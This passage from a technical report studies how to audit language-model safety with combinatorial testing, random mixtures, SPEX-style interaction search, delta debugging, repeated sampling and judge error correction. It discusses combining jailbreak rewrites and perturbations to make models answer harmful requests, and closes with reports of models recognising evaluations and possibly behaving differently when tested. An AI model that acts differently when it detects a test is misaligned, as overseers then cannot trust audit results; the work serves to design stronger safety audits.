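Testers can also measure how many combinations an existing test set covers, even if nobody designed it as an array. Kuhn gives an example with four on-off conditions and the tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. The first two conditions take the settings 00, 01 and 10 but never 11, so their coverage is 75%. Across all six pairs of conditions, the tests cover 19 of the 24 possible settings, or 79%. Testers can use the missing settings to choose which tests to add, and three more tests complete the coverage.

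Conventional test sets vary a lot in how many small combinations they cover. In NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016), tests of spacecraft control software covered 94% of settings for pairs and 83% for groups of three. For a train control system, coverage fell from 83% for pairs to 32% for groups of four and 10% for groups of six. Six test sets for data analytics software covered 12% to 65% of settings for pairs.

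A high coverage percentage can be misleading in a safety audit. If an auditor switches on ten perturbations one at a time, each pair takes three of its four possible settings (00, 01 and 10). The tests cover 75% of all settings for pairs but never combine two perturbations. An audit report should separately state how many pairs the auditor tested with both perturbations present.

### Covering arrays for language models

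Covering arrays are easiest to use for settings that always have some value. Suppose an auditor wants to test five languages, four system prompts, three temperatures, three conversation lengths, two tool settings, and prompts with and without a fictional story. These settings have 720 full combinations. Covering all pairs takes at least 20 tests, because every language must occur with every system prompt, and a good array would not need many more. Each test would have to cover a set of harmful requests, which multiplies the number of model queries.

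Jailbreak techniques that the auditor can switch on or off are harder to fit into an array. An array needs few tests because each test combines many conditions, often about half of them. With the twelve rewriting techniques that Bugnot and colleagues tested, a typical test might translate, encrypt, scramble and paraphrase the same request, and the model might no longer understand it. Scrambling already spoiled most of the two-step chains that began with it. If the auditor allows only two rewrites in each test, every pair needs its own test.

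Researchers have mostly used these methods to test consistency rather than safety. Garn, Kampel and Leithner (2023), in *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing*, replaced words in yes-or-no questions with synonyms. Each replaceable word was a condition, its synonyms were the values, and the tests covered every combination of synonyms for any two words. The new questions were supposed to mean the same as the originals, so the correct answers were already known. They ran the tests on T5 and LLaMA, two older models, and concluded that the method was workable. But a synonym can slightly change a question's meaning, so a different answer may not be an error.

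Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, changed the order of the answers to multiple-choice questions. Four answers can appear in 24 orders. The researchers used a sequence covering array of six orders, which puts any three of the answers in every possible relative order. A question counted as a failure if GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its original answer in any of the six.

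The failure rate ranged from 21% of questions in marketing to 98% in algebra. High accuracy did not guarantee consistency. The model answered 88% of the marketing questions correctly in their original order but changed its answer to about a fifth of them when the order changed.

For four subjects, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried every order. The array's six orders found 78% of the failures that all the orders found in US foreign policy, 88% in computer science, 90% in business ethics and 100% in algebra. The six orders took about a quarter of the tests, but the study didn't compare them with six random orders, so it can't show how much the array contributed.

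The missed failures may have depended on the order of all four answers, or on an answer's exact position, which the array doesn't fully cover. In the six orders and the original, the answers that were originally first and last never appear third, and the answer that was originally third never appears second. Other studies have found that models prefer certain positions, so this gap could matter. Randomness could also explain the missed failures, because GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes gave different answers to the same question in the same order, and a larger set of tests had more chances to record a change. Covering arrays normally include each setting at least once because ordinary software gives the same result every time, but a language model may need repeated tests.

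Researchers have also proposed measuring the coverage of jailbreak tests by looking inside the model. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tested several such measures in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, including neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold. Jailbreak prompts and ordinary prompts activated noticeably different sets of neurons, and a classifier based on these differences told them apart with an average accuracy of 93.6%. This suggests that a set of ordinary prompts leaves some internal states untested, but it doesn't show which combinations of perturbations are missing.

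*RACC* (2026) comes closer to combinatorial coverage. It extracts safety-related concepts from a model's internal representations and measures whether a set of jailbreak prompts covers them individually and in combination. An auditor could use this to find gaps that a list of prompt techniques would not reveal. However, covering two concepts together is different from covering two perturbations together, because a single prompt technique might activate both concepts and a combination of two techniques might activate neither.

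### Does the interaction rule hold for language models?

The proposed explanation for the interaction rule doesn't carry over directly to language models. A language model's activations combine information from the whole prompt, so many small influences can contribute to one decision. The model has no line of code that checks for a translation and then for a fictional story.

The threshold model shows how a failure could need more than six conditions. Suppose a harmful request has a refusal score of 5, the model refuses whenever the score is above 2, and each of 20 perturbations subtracts 0.4. The model still refuses after seven perturbations, which leave a score of 2.2, but answers after eight, which reduce it to 1.8. The interaction strength is therefore 8, and an auditor who tried every group of six separately would miss the failure.

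A covering array could still find this failure easily, because any eight of the 20 perturbations are enough. If each perturbation has a 50% chance of being included in a test, about 87% of tests will include at least eight. So a high interaction strength does not by itself make a failure hard to find. Failures are harder to find when they need a particular group of conditions or disappear when other conditions are present. For example, Hausa made Claude safer in some of Said and Sani's tests, so including it in a test could hide a weakness that another perturbation would have revealed.

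Choosing representative values is also less reliable. A specification can state that 10:20 and 14:33 should have the same effect, but nothing guarantees that two fictional stories do. Zhou, Yao and colleagues found that different requests failed under different wordings, even though the wordings were meant to be equivalent. If an auditor uses one story to represent all stories, complete coverage of pairs applies only to that story.

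There is little direct evidence on interaction strength in language models. Many failures need only one perturbation, such as fictional framing or the past tense. Some need two. For example, Qwen 14B answered a counterfeiting request only when Li and colleagues combined steering with a prompt attack. Skilled red-teamers also use attacks with several components, but an attack may not need all of them, so the number of components is only an upper limit on its interaction strength.

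None of these studies provides the equivalent of NIST's failure counts. Researchers could produce one by stripping successful jailbreaks from many sources down to the components they need and counting those components, although this would include only jailbreaks already found. Until such data exist, an auditor has no empirical basis for assuming that covering groups of up to six perturbations would catch nearly all failures. The auditor can still report which groups the tests covered, since that claim doesn't depend on the interaction rule.

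## Can dangerous combinations be found without testing them all?

An auditor can find many dangerous combinations without listing them, by switching conditions on at random and comparing the tests that fail with those that don't. This works when an interaction changes how often tests fail with its individual conditions switched on. Some interactions don't change those failure rates, and others change them too little to measure.

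### Random mixtures

Suppose an auditor has 20 conditions and tosses a coin in every test to decide whether each one is on or off. A failure that needs *t* particular conditions to be on then appears in a fraction 2^−t of tests. That fraction doubles among tests where a given one of those conditions is on, because only the other *t* − 1 are left to chance, and it is zero among tests where that condition is off.

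| Conditions needed | Failures in all tests | In tests with one needed condition | In tests without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 0% |

In the truth table, changing only A had no visible effect because B stayed off. In random mixtures, B is on in half of the tests that include A, so the auditor can detect A's contribution even without suspecting B.

If the dangerous combination is the only cause of failure, every failing test contains all of its conditions. An irrelevant condition has only about a one in a thousand chance of appearing in all of ten failing tests, so ten failures are nearly always enough to identify the combination from the 20 conditions. Getting ten failures takes about 40 tests when *t* = 2 and 640 when *t* = 6, whereas there are 38,760 ways to choose six conditions from 20.

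Unrelated failures make this harder. If the model fails on 5% of tests for other reasons, a condition needed for a six-way failure raises the failure rate only from 5% to about 8%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 2,000 tests. For a two-way failure, the rate rises to more than 50%, and a few dozen tests are enough.

Switching conditions on more often helps only up to a point. If each condition is on in 80% of tests, all six needed conditions occur together in 26% of them. But if the failure also needs a seventh condition to be off, the share falls to 5%. Software testers have a similar problem. Groce, Zhang and colleagues proposed swarm testing, in which each randomly generated configuration leaves out some features. This improved coverage and fault detection, partly because some features stop a program from reaching interesting behaviour.

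Regehr's *Better Random Testing by Leaving Features Out* gives the example of a stack, a data structure where "push" adds an item and "pop" removes one. If a coin flip chooses each of a test's 100 calls, the test will almost never contain only pushes. If a coin flip instead decides whether each operation is available during the test, there is a one in four chance that only pushes are allowed. Similarly, an auditor who picks a technique at random for each turn of a long chatbot conversation will rarely produce a conversation in which a common technique never appears.

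Random assignment also supports causal conclusions. Giarrusso and colleagues could not draw these from their data because their students chose their own techniques. In software testing, Groce, Zhang and colleagues showed that large random test runs with varied features can uncover causal links between what a test contains and what the program does.

The auditor can then concentrate on the suspected conditions. In *Generating Focused Random Tests Using Directed Swarm Testing*, Alipour, Groce and colleagues use statistics to steer random tests towards a chosen part of a program. In the six-way example, keeping two of the needed conditions on in every test would raise the failure rate from one in 64 to one in 16.

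Jailbreak rewrites need a lower probability, because a request with half a dozen rewrites applied may become unreadable. If each of twelve rewrites has a one in six chance of being used, a test contains two on average, and any given pair appears in only one test in 36.

### Interactions that leave no trace

A lamp can be wired to a switch at each end of a staircase so that it is on when exactly one switch is up. If someone sets both switches at random, the lamp is on half the time whether the first switch is up or down, and the same is true of the second. Knowing the position of one switch therefore doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, although the two positions together determine it.

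Under a parity rule, the outcome depends on whether an odd or even number of conditions is on. If a model followed such a rule, an auditor would see plenty of failures in random mixtures, but comparing conditions one at a time would not show which ones were responsible. If the rule involved *t* conditions, comparing groups of fewer than *t* would not show a difference either. The auditor can reuse the same results to check larger groups, but 20 conditions form 38,760 groups of six. At the usual 5% significance level, about 1,900 of those groups would appear significant by chance alone.

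Changing one condition at a time would expose this rule immediately, because flipping either switch from the starting position turns on the lamp. Testing single changes takes little effort and can catch failures that random mixtures obscure, so an auditor has good reason to run both kinds of test.

Exact parity may be rare in language models, but partial cancellation occurs. In Said and Sani's tests, Hausa had opposite effects on Claude's safety in different time frames, so averaging over the time frames would partly hide both effects.

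### Fractional factorial designs

A fractional factorial design tests a planned subset of the possible combinations. The four-test covering array for three conditions is also a fractional factorial design. Suppose A and B together cause a failure and C has no effect.

| Test (ABC) | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 000 | refuses |
| 011 | refuses |
| 101 | refuses |
| 110 | answers |

The tests expose the failure but are misleading about its cause. The model answers in one of the two tests without C and in neither of the two with C, so C looks protective. But C is on in these tests only when exactly one of A and B is on, so the comparison that measures C's effect also measures the interaction between A and B.

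Statisticians call two effects aliased when the same comparison measures both. Repeating the four tests can't separate them, but adding test 111 would help here. If the model answers again, C doesn't prevent the failure.

Designers try to choose tests so that the effects they care about share a comparison only with effects they expect to be negligible. With five conditions, 16 of the 32 possible tests are enough to separate all the single effects and pairwise interactions from one another. Each pairwise interaction then shares a comparison with a three-way interaction, and each single effect with a four-way one. Half the tests are therefore enough if these larger interactions are negligible, but whether they are is an open question for language models.

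### SPEX

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use aliasing as a search method, which they designed to explain why a model gave a particular output. The method removes many different subsets of the input's parts, such as words or sentences, and records how a numerical measure of the output changes. It treats this measure as a function of on-off variables, one for each part.

Any such function is a sum of parity terms:

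f(m) = Σ F(S) × (−1)^(number of parts in S that are present)

Here m records which parts are present, the sum runs over every group S of parts, and F(S) is the Fourier coefficient of S. If f equals 1 when A and B are both present and 0 otherwise, as in the truth table, there are four coefficients.

| Group | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| none | 1/4 |
| A | −1/4 |
| B | −1/4 |
| A and B | 1/4 |

With both present, the two negative coefficients are multiplied by −1, and the total is 1. With only A present, the total is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0.

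With 100 parts, there are 2^100 coefficients, far too many to estimate separately. Kang and colleagues assume that only a few are large and that these involve small groups of parts. They then recover the large ones in three steps.

The first step is to choose the subsets to remove so that the coefficients combine into 256 sums. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient. Such a sum gives that coefficient's size but doesn't identify its group.

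Repeating the measurements with some parts flipped, so that present parts become absent and absent parts become present, identifies the group. The coefficient's sign reverses only when an odd number of the group's members are flipped. For example, if the unknown group is parts 2 and 3 out of four, flipping part 2 or part 3 alone reverses the sign, while flipping part 1 or part 4 does not. With 1,000 parts, flipping them one at a time would take 1,000 rounds. An error-correcting code, of the kind used to repair garbled messages, reduces this to roughly 50.

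Finally, the algorithm subtracts the coefficients it has identified from the sums that contain them. A sum that had two large coefficients may then have only one, so the algorithm repeats the search until it finds no more. It groups the coefficients in three different ways, because two that are in the same sum in one grouping will probably be in different sums in another.

SPEX can measure interactions in inputs with about 1,000 parts, whereas earlier methods could handle only about 20. On film reviews and two question-answering tasks, it predicted the effect of removing new sets of parts up to 20% better than methods that score each part separately. But with 100 parts, it needs about 20,000 runs of the model, which is far fewer than testing all 75 million groups of five would take but still a lot of computation.

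In one case study, GPT-4o mini answered a harmless variant of the trolley problem wrongly 92% of the time. SPEX attributed the error to an interaction among four words: the two instances of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing all four with synonyms almost eliminated the error, while replacing only "trolley" had little effect. If the error had depended on all four exact words, replacing "trolley" would have stopped it. Perhaps the replacement, "tram", was close enough in meaning, or the remaining words were enough to cause the error. Testing every subset of the four replacements would take only 16 versions of the question.

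### ProxySPEX and the traces of large interactions

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold. The method removes random subsets of the input and trains a substitute model that needs little compute to predict the results. The substitute is a set of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. An algorithm then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without running the language model again. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the substitute's accuracy on reviews and image captions.

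The method relies on the conditions in a large interaction also having effects individually or in smaller groups. A decision tree usually splits first on a condition that matters by itself, then on others that matter within that branch. The truth table has these smaller effects, since A and B each have a coefficient as large as the pair's, but the staircase lamp does not.

To check how often real models have these traces, Butler and colleagues listed the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one member at a time from each. On average, more than 80% of the smaller groups were also on the list. However, this average includes single parts, whose only smaller group is the empty one, which is almost always on the list. In the paper's example, the score is 87.5% even though the only pair has just one of its two members on the list. Two other measures, only one of them stricter, also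 supported the assumption, but they too count single parts.

To remove the traces, Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten random groups of five, with no effects from smaller groups. ProxySPEX's decision trees predicted it poorly. An audit that relied on ProxySPEX could therefore miss a behaviour that follows a parity rule. SPEX would detect such a behaviour easily, because a parity rule has only one large coefficient apart from the constant.

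A six-way interaction leaves traces, but it splits into 64 coefficients of size 1/64. According to *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), *ProxySPEX* keeps the largest coefficients until their squares make up 95% of the sum of all the squared coefficients. Suppose three ordinary conditions each change the output by one point, and a dangerous six-way combination also changes it by one point. The six-way combination contributes about 2% of that sum, so the method could discard it entirely and still predict almost every test correctly.

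### Could these methods audit safety?

The applications in these papers include sentiment analysis, question answering, image captions, the influence of training images, and attention heads in a history test, but no safety audits. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) rate SPEX, which Yu co-authored, as only partly meeting three of their five standards of evidence and not meeting the other two. They note that its developers tested it on only a handful of datasets.

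An audit could treat perturbations as the on-off variables. At the largest sampling budget used in most of the ProxySPEX experiments, an audit of 20 perturbations would test about 700 random combinations. If the auditor tried 100 harmful requests on each combination, they would have to collect and label about 70,000 answers. This is only a rough guide, because the experiments used at least 60 variables and none involved refusal.

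A graded measure of refusal would make the search easier than a yes-or-no label would. In the threshold model's example, an auditor who could measure the score would see that A and B each remove two of the three points of margin, and would predict that the pair fails without testing it. Chatbots don't output such a score, but an auditor with access to a chatbot's internals could look for one.

The attention-head experiment is the closest to the search for hidden backups discussed earlier. Butler and colleagues disabled random subsets of 96 heads in three layers of Llama-3.1 8B and measured accuracy on history questions. The 5,000 runs took about two and a half hours on one chip. Measuring refusals instead of accuracy would make this a search for interacting safety components.

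Modelling interactions may not always be worth the extra computation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a method without interactions located the heads needed for mathematics about as well as ProxySPEX. That method used 300 runs to search 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX used 500 to search 96. But ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its usual number of runs in this comparison, and finding a task's most important heads is easier than finding its backup heads.

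### Reducing a failure to its causes

Once any search has produced a failing test, the auditor can narrow down which conditions cause the failure. Software engineers call this delta debugging. They remove a block of conditions, leave it out if the failure persists, and put it back if the failure disappears. They then split the remaining blocks and repeat. If a model answers a harmful request when ten conditions are on, but only conditions 3 and 8 matter, this process removes the other eight.

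| Test | Conditions left on | What the model does | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–10 | refuses | something in 1–5 is needed |
| 2 | 1–5 | refuses | something in 6–10 is needed |
| 3 | 3–10 | answers | 1 and 2 can go |
| 4 | 3–5, 8–10 | answers | 6 and 7 can go |
| 5 | 4, 5, 8–10 | refuses | 3 is needed |
| 6 | 3, 8–10 | answers | 4 and 5 can go |
| 7 | 3, 9, 10 | refuses | 8 is needed |
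| 8 | 3, 8 | answers | 9 and 10 can go |
| 9 | 3 | refuses | 3 is not enough |
| 10 | 8 | refuses | 8 is not enough |

Removing the conditions one at a time would also have taken ten tests. Removing them in blocks takes fewer tests when there are many more conditions. If two of 1,000 conditions matter, removing each condition individually takes 1,000 tests, while repeated halving takes about 40.

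Removing any single condition from the final set would stop the failure. The original test may contain other such sets, including smaller ones. If conditions 5 and 9 could also cause the failure together, test 5 would still produce it without condition 3, and the auditor would end with 5 and 9 and overlook 3 and 8. To look for a second pair, the auditor could switch off condition 5 and run the original test again.

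With a language model, each step also needs repeated attempts. If the full combination succeeds only 30% of the time, a single refusal after removing a condition is very weak evidence that the condition was necessary. Ten refusals in a row would occur about 3% of the time even if the condition were irrelevant.

The same procedure can isolate a hidden protection, if the auditor removes conditions for as long as the protective behaviour survives.

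### Guided search

Testing random combinations is inefficient when failures are rare. A guided search uses earlier results to choose the next test. Rainbow Teaming, a system from 2024, does this with a method called quality-diversity search. It keeps a grid in which each cell represents a combination, such as a type of harm and a style of attack. It stores the most successful prompt for each cell and alters stored prompts to fill or improve other cells. The finished grid shows where the search succeeded, but a cell without a successful prompt may reflect either a weak search or a safe model.

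More recent systems use language-model agents to search. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes separate agents for investigating a model, building evaluations and combining the findings. Unlike a fixed design, an investigator agent can follow up a strange answer and try conditions that nobody listed in advance. But each choice depends on what the agent has already seen, so its tests are not a random sample of any defined set, and a second run may explore different conditions.

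Auditors with access to a model's internals can search with less computation. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026) used internal signals to select conditions, and pairs of conditions, that weaken refusal. They estimated that selecting the conditions this way took 94% less computation than using the model's responses, with similar success.

Bayesian experimental design is a more formal way to choose tests. A statistical model predicts the outcome of every possible test, along with its uncertainty, and the tester runs the one expected to be most informative. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this to power grids, firefighting drones and traffic routes. Its method also favours scenarios that match stated ethical preferences, and it produced up to twice as many of the best test cases as other methods.

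The approach assumes that the tester knows the full range of scenarios in advance. The statistical model in *SEED-SET* also infers the outcome of an untested scenario from similar ones. If a failure appears only when six conditions coincide, the similar scenarios could all be safe, and the model would then predict with some confidence that the failing scenario is safe too.

### Coverage inside the model

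An auditor can also choose tests by the internal states they produce. *RACC* finds the 64 directions along which the model's activations vary most across 100 harmful prompts, and treats them as safety concepts. One of its six measures is the share of the 2,016 pairs of these directions in which both are strongly active on the same test prompt.

*RACC* distinguishes useful tests from useless ones better than counting active neurons does. Adding harmless prompts to one test set raised the neuron-based score by an average of 22%, but raised *RACC*'s combined score by less than 1%. Adding successful jailbreaks raised *RACC*'s score by 8%. When half of a pool of candidate prompts were harmless or merely reworded, 75% of the prompts in the first half of the best *RACC* version's selection were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron-based measure.

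The results also show that a test set can reach almost complete coverage and still miss failures. On Qwen, one of three models tested, plain harmful requests alone covered practically every pair of directions, so adding successful jailbreaks could hardly raise the score, even though they had revealed new failures. A stricter threshold for counting a direction as active might have left some room for the score to rise.

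Coverage also depends on the 100 prompts used to find the directions. When the tests contained only types of harm that were missing from those prompts, the measures for combinations of concepts fell by about a third. An auditor who left a type of harm out of those prompts could therefore reach high coverage without testing it, and might reject tests for it as uninformative.

### When the search finds nothing

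The methods differ most in what an auditor can conclude from an empty result.

| Method | What it can find | What an empty result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random mixtures | failures that are fairly common among the mixtures | failures are uncommon among such mixtures |
| Fractional factorial design | single effects and small interactions | those effects are small, if their aliases are negligible |
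| SPEX and ProxySPEX | the strongest interactions affecting an output | no strong interaction, if the method's assumptions hold |
| Delta debugging | the conditions behind a known failure | nothing, since it needs a failure to start from |
| Guided search | rare failures, sometimes under unlisted conditions | this search failed within its budget |
| Representation-based coverage | gaps in a set of prompts | the prompts reached the chosen internal states |

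Random mixtures are less efficient than a good guided search, but their clean results are easier to interpret. After 200 clean random tests, the chance of having missed a given two-way failure is practically zero. For a six-way failure it is about 4%, and for a ten-way failure it is 82%. These figures assume that the model fails whenever the combination is present. The same chances can't be calculated for an investigator agent's 200 clean tests, because nobody knows how likely the agent was to try any given combination. An auditor who uses both methods should therefore keep the random tests separate, and fix their number before seeing what the agent finds.

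## Why can a test that includes the dangerous combination still miss it?

The odds given for 200 clean random tests hold only if the model fails every time the dangerous combination is present and the auditor notices. But one condition may stop another from acting, the model may happen to refuse on that attempt, the judge may mislabel the answer, or the model may behave differently because it recognises the test.

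### Masking

Masking occurs when one condition prevents another from having its effect in the same test. Suppose a model answers a harmful request that is both translated and wrapped in a story, but always refuses if the user admits to wanting to hurt someone. A test with all three conditions ends in a refusal. It counts as covering translation with the story, but it can't detect that the pair makes the model answer.

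A single masking condition can undo much of a small covering array's coverage. In the six-test array for ten on-off conditions, each condition is on in three tests. If the admission is one of the ten, three tests end in refusals regardless of the other conditions. Another test has every condition off, which leaves two. Nine of the 36 pairs formed by the other conditions are never on together in either remaining test, but the auditor would still report complete coverage of pairs.

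Adding more harmful questions had a similar effect on Kim and colleagues' batch attack, which stopped working on GPT-5.3 when a batch contained three of them.

One condition can also mask another by garbling the model's answer. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sent 90 safety-related prompts to four models 100 times each at temperature 0, and labelled gibberish separately from safe and harmful answers. About 6% of the answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b were gibberish. The model's failure rate was 1.7% if gibberish didn't count as a failure and 7.8% if it did. Neither figure shows what the model would have written if its answers had stayed coherent, so an auditor should report gibberish answers as invalid tests. The prompts weren't disguised, and stacking several rewrites could produce more gibberish.

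A persistence check, such as Bugnot and colleagues' search for traces of both rewrites, detects when one rewrite has erased the other. It doesn't detect when the model can't decode the prompt, or when it refuses because of a single conspicuous element. An auditor could test decoding by applying the same rewrites to a harmless request and seeing whether the answer makes sense. The auditor could also look for conditions that trigger refusals by adding each one in turn to a jailbreak that already works on the model. If the jailbreak stops working, the added condition is masking it.

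The auditor then needs to re-test without the masking condition. In the example, a new array for the other nine conditions takes six more tests, all without the admission. The original refusals remain valid for prompts that contain the admission. A masking condition that attackers can't remove, such as a fixed system prompt, is a real protection, and the auditor should report results both with and without it.

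### Chance

Even when every condition acts, a model that chooses its words partly at random may refuse on one attempt and answer on the next. If it fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate per attempt | Attempts needed | Chance that three attempts miss it |
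|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 51% |
| 5% | 59 | 86% |
| 1% | 299 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99.7% |

If a rare failure occurs with probability p on each attempt, a tester needs about 3/p independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Broadwater cautions that attempts on a deployed system may not be fully independent, which can make this estimate too optimistic.

If the 59 attempts each use a different request, and the requests' failure rates average 5%, the auditor still has at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. But if only one request ever fails, and only 5% of the time, the auditor has to send that request 59 times for the same chance, without knowing in advance which one it is.

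In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often a model's response to the same request changes. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights, using five random seeds (numbers that determine the sequence of random choices) at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed between seeds for 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. For Gemma 3 12B, it rose from 4.9% to 12.6%.

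Many of these changes were between refusal and a partial answer. Across all 20 responses, the label changed at least once for 24.9% of requests on average, but for only 11.4% if partial answers counted as refusals. The instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen classed 89% of those 112 requests as unstable, meaning that the most common label applied to fewer than 16 of the 20 responses. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable.

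Raising the temperature is not a reliable way to expose failures. In Larsen's tests, full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0%, possibly because the text had become less coherent. Broadwater found that gpt-oss-20b's failure rate, which included gibberish, fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8. Testing only at temperature 0 can also miss failures, because users at higher temperatures see more varied answers. Zhou and colleagues found that repeating a request at temperature 0 may add little.

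Larsen recommends at least three responses per request, because the most common label among three matches the most common label among all 20 about 95% of the time. This sample size is useful for describing a model's typical behaviour but not for finding rare failures. If a model refuses 19 times and complies once, its most common label is "refusal", so three refusals count as correct even though the test missed the failure.

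Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, show how much a few repeats can miss. They sent 5,694 prompts to two small open models, first five times each and then 150 times each in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 attempts | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 attempts | 7.54% | 0.63% |
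| Prompts with a failure, 5 attempts | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 attempts | 1,554 | 290 |

Five attempts were enough to estimate the average failure rate, but they missed about half of the prompts that could make Qwen fail and most of those that could make Gemma fail. An auditor who wants to identify the dangerous combinations therefore needs many more repeats than one who wants only an average.

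Repeating every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict where extra attempts would be most useful. They trained a classifier on the results of the first five attempts, using the wording and meaning of each prompt, and ranked the prompts that had not yet failed. The top 10% contained 25.4% of the remaining failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. For Qwen, a much simpler method, ranking prompts by how closely they resembled ones that had already failed, found about 24%.

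An auditor could rank combinations in the same way, giving more repeats to those whose individual conditions have already caused failures. But in the truth table, neither condition causes failures alone, so this ranking would put the dangerous pair near the bottom. The auditor should therefore reserve some repeats for combinations chosen at random.

### Wrong labels

More repeats also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. Bugnot and colleagues measured an overall accuracy of 94.35% for their judge. Suppose a judge is that accurate on both safe and unsafe answers, and the auditor gives it 10,000 answers, of which 1% are unsafe.

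| | Judge marks as unsafe | Judge marks as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unsafe answers | 94 | 6 |
| 9,900 safe answers | 559 | 9,341 |

The judge catches almost all of the real failures, but only 94 of the 653 answers it flags are unsafe, so the failure rate appears to be 6.5% instead of 1%. If the judge's errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 59 safe answers to the same request about 97% of the time. An auditor who repeated every combination 59 times and counted any flagged answer as a failure would conclude that almost every combination was dangerous.

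If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, they can correct the average:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The corrected estimate here is (0.0654 − 0.0565) / (0.9435 − 0.0565), or about 1%. When failures are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change this estimate considerably. Assuming a rate of 5% instead of 5.65% would raise it to 1.7%. The formula also doesn't identify which flagged answers are unsafe.

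Even much lower error rates can matter over many repeats. If the judge wrongly flagged one in every thousand safe answers, a prompt that always received safe answers would have a 14% chance of being flagged at least once in 150 attempts. In Broadwater and Broadwater's study, 16% of the Qwen prompts that passed the first five attempts failed later, so false alarms could account for some of these failures. For Gemma, only 3.8% failed later, which suggests that false alarms were rarer than one in a thousand on most prompts. One of the researchers labelled 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. The researcher disagreed with about a fifth of the judge's failure labels.

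People can check all 653 flagged answers in the example, but the six missed failures are harder to find by hand because they are scattered among 9,347 answers marked as safe. A random sample of 500 of those would probably contain none. A second judge could check all the answers with less human effort. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first judge's, the two judges would agree in flagging about 89 of the unsafe answers and only 32 of the safe ones.

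Real judges often make mistakes on the same difficult answers, and they may also define failure differently. Larsen had two judges label about 35,000 answers. They agreed on 89.1%, but mostly because both marked so many as refusals. Of the 3,453 answers that at least one judge marked as full compliance, only 41% were marked that way by both. A single judge can also label the same answer differently each time. Among 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same answer five times, Larsen's main judge gave inconsistent labels for nine, probably partly because its temperature was not set to 0.

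*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured where the uncertainty in an average safety rating comes from. Three judge models rated 141 answers under several wordings of their instructions. Differences between the judges, including disagreements about particular answers and different reactions to the wording, accounted for 73% of the variance. Random variation between a judge's repeated ratings of the same answer accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings reduced the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge with one wording. Repeating the ratings more times, at 120 times the cost, reduced it by only another 5%.

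Averaging several judges doesn't correct a mistake they all make, so the auditor still needs some human labels that cover the conditions in the audit. If the judge has the same error rates under every condition, it makes real differences look slightly smaller but doesn't create false ones. But if the judge can't decode encoded text and marks all of it as safe, a combination that makes the model give a harmful encoded answer will appear to make the model safer. The auditor should check the judge separately on the conditions most likely to cause errors, and on combinations of them.

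### The test as a condition

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. If a model fails only when two perturbations coincide and it does not recognise a test, an audit that includes both perturbations may still miss the failure. Repeating the audit does not help if every prompt looks like a test to the model.

Anthropic has met this problem repeatedly with its Claude models. In October 2025, it did not publish the full results of testing Claude Haiku 4.5 in scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. According to the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the model often stated that it was in a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations.

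Models can also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a tool that turns the model's activations into short written summaries. In one test, a simulated user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation as if the situation were real, but the summaries described a safety evaluation.

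In its automated audits, Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of being tested in 7.6% of its turns, though the model mostly left this unstated. Another 9.4% had ambiguous signs. In transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding, the figure was about 0.3%, or seven turns out of roughly 2,700. The difference suggests that the audits looked more like tests than ordinary coding did. But real high-stakes requests may also look like tests, so coding is an imperfect comparison. Scenarios with especially high awareness did not produce obviously different alignment scores.

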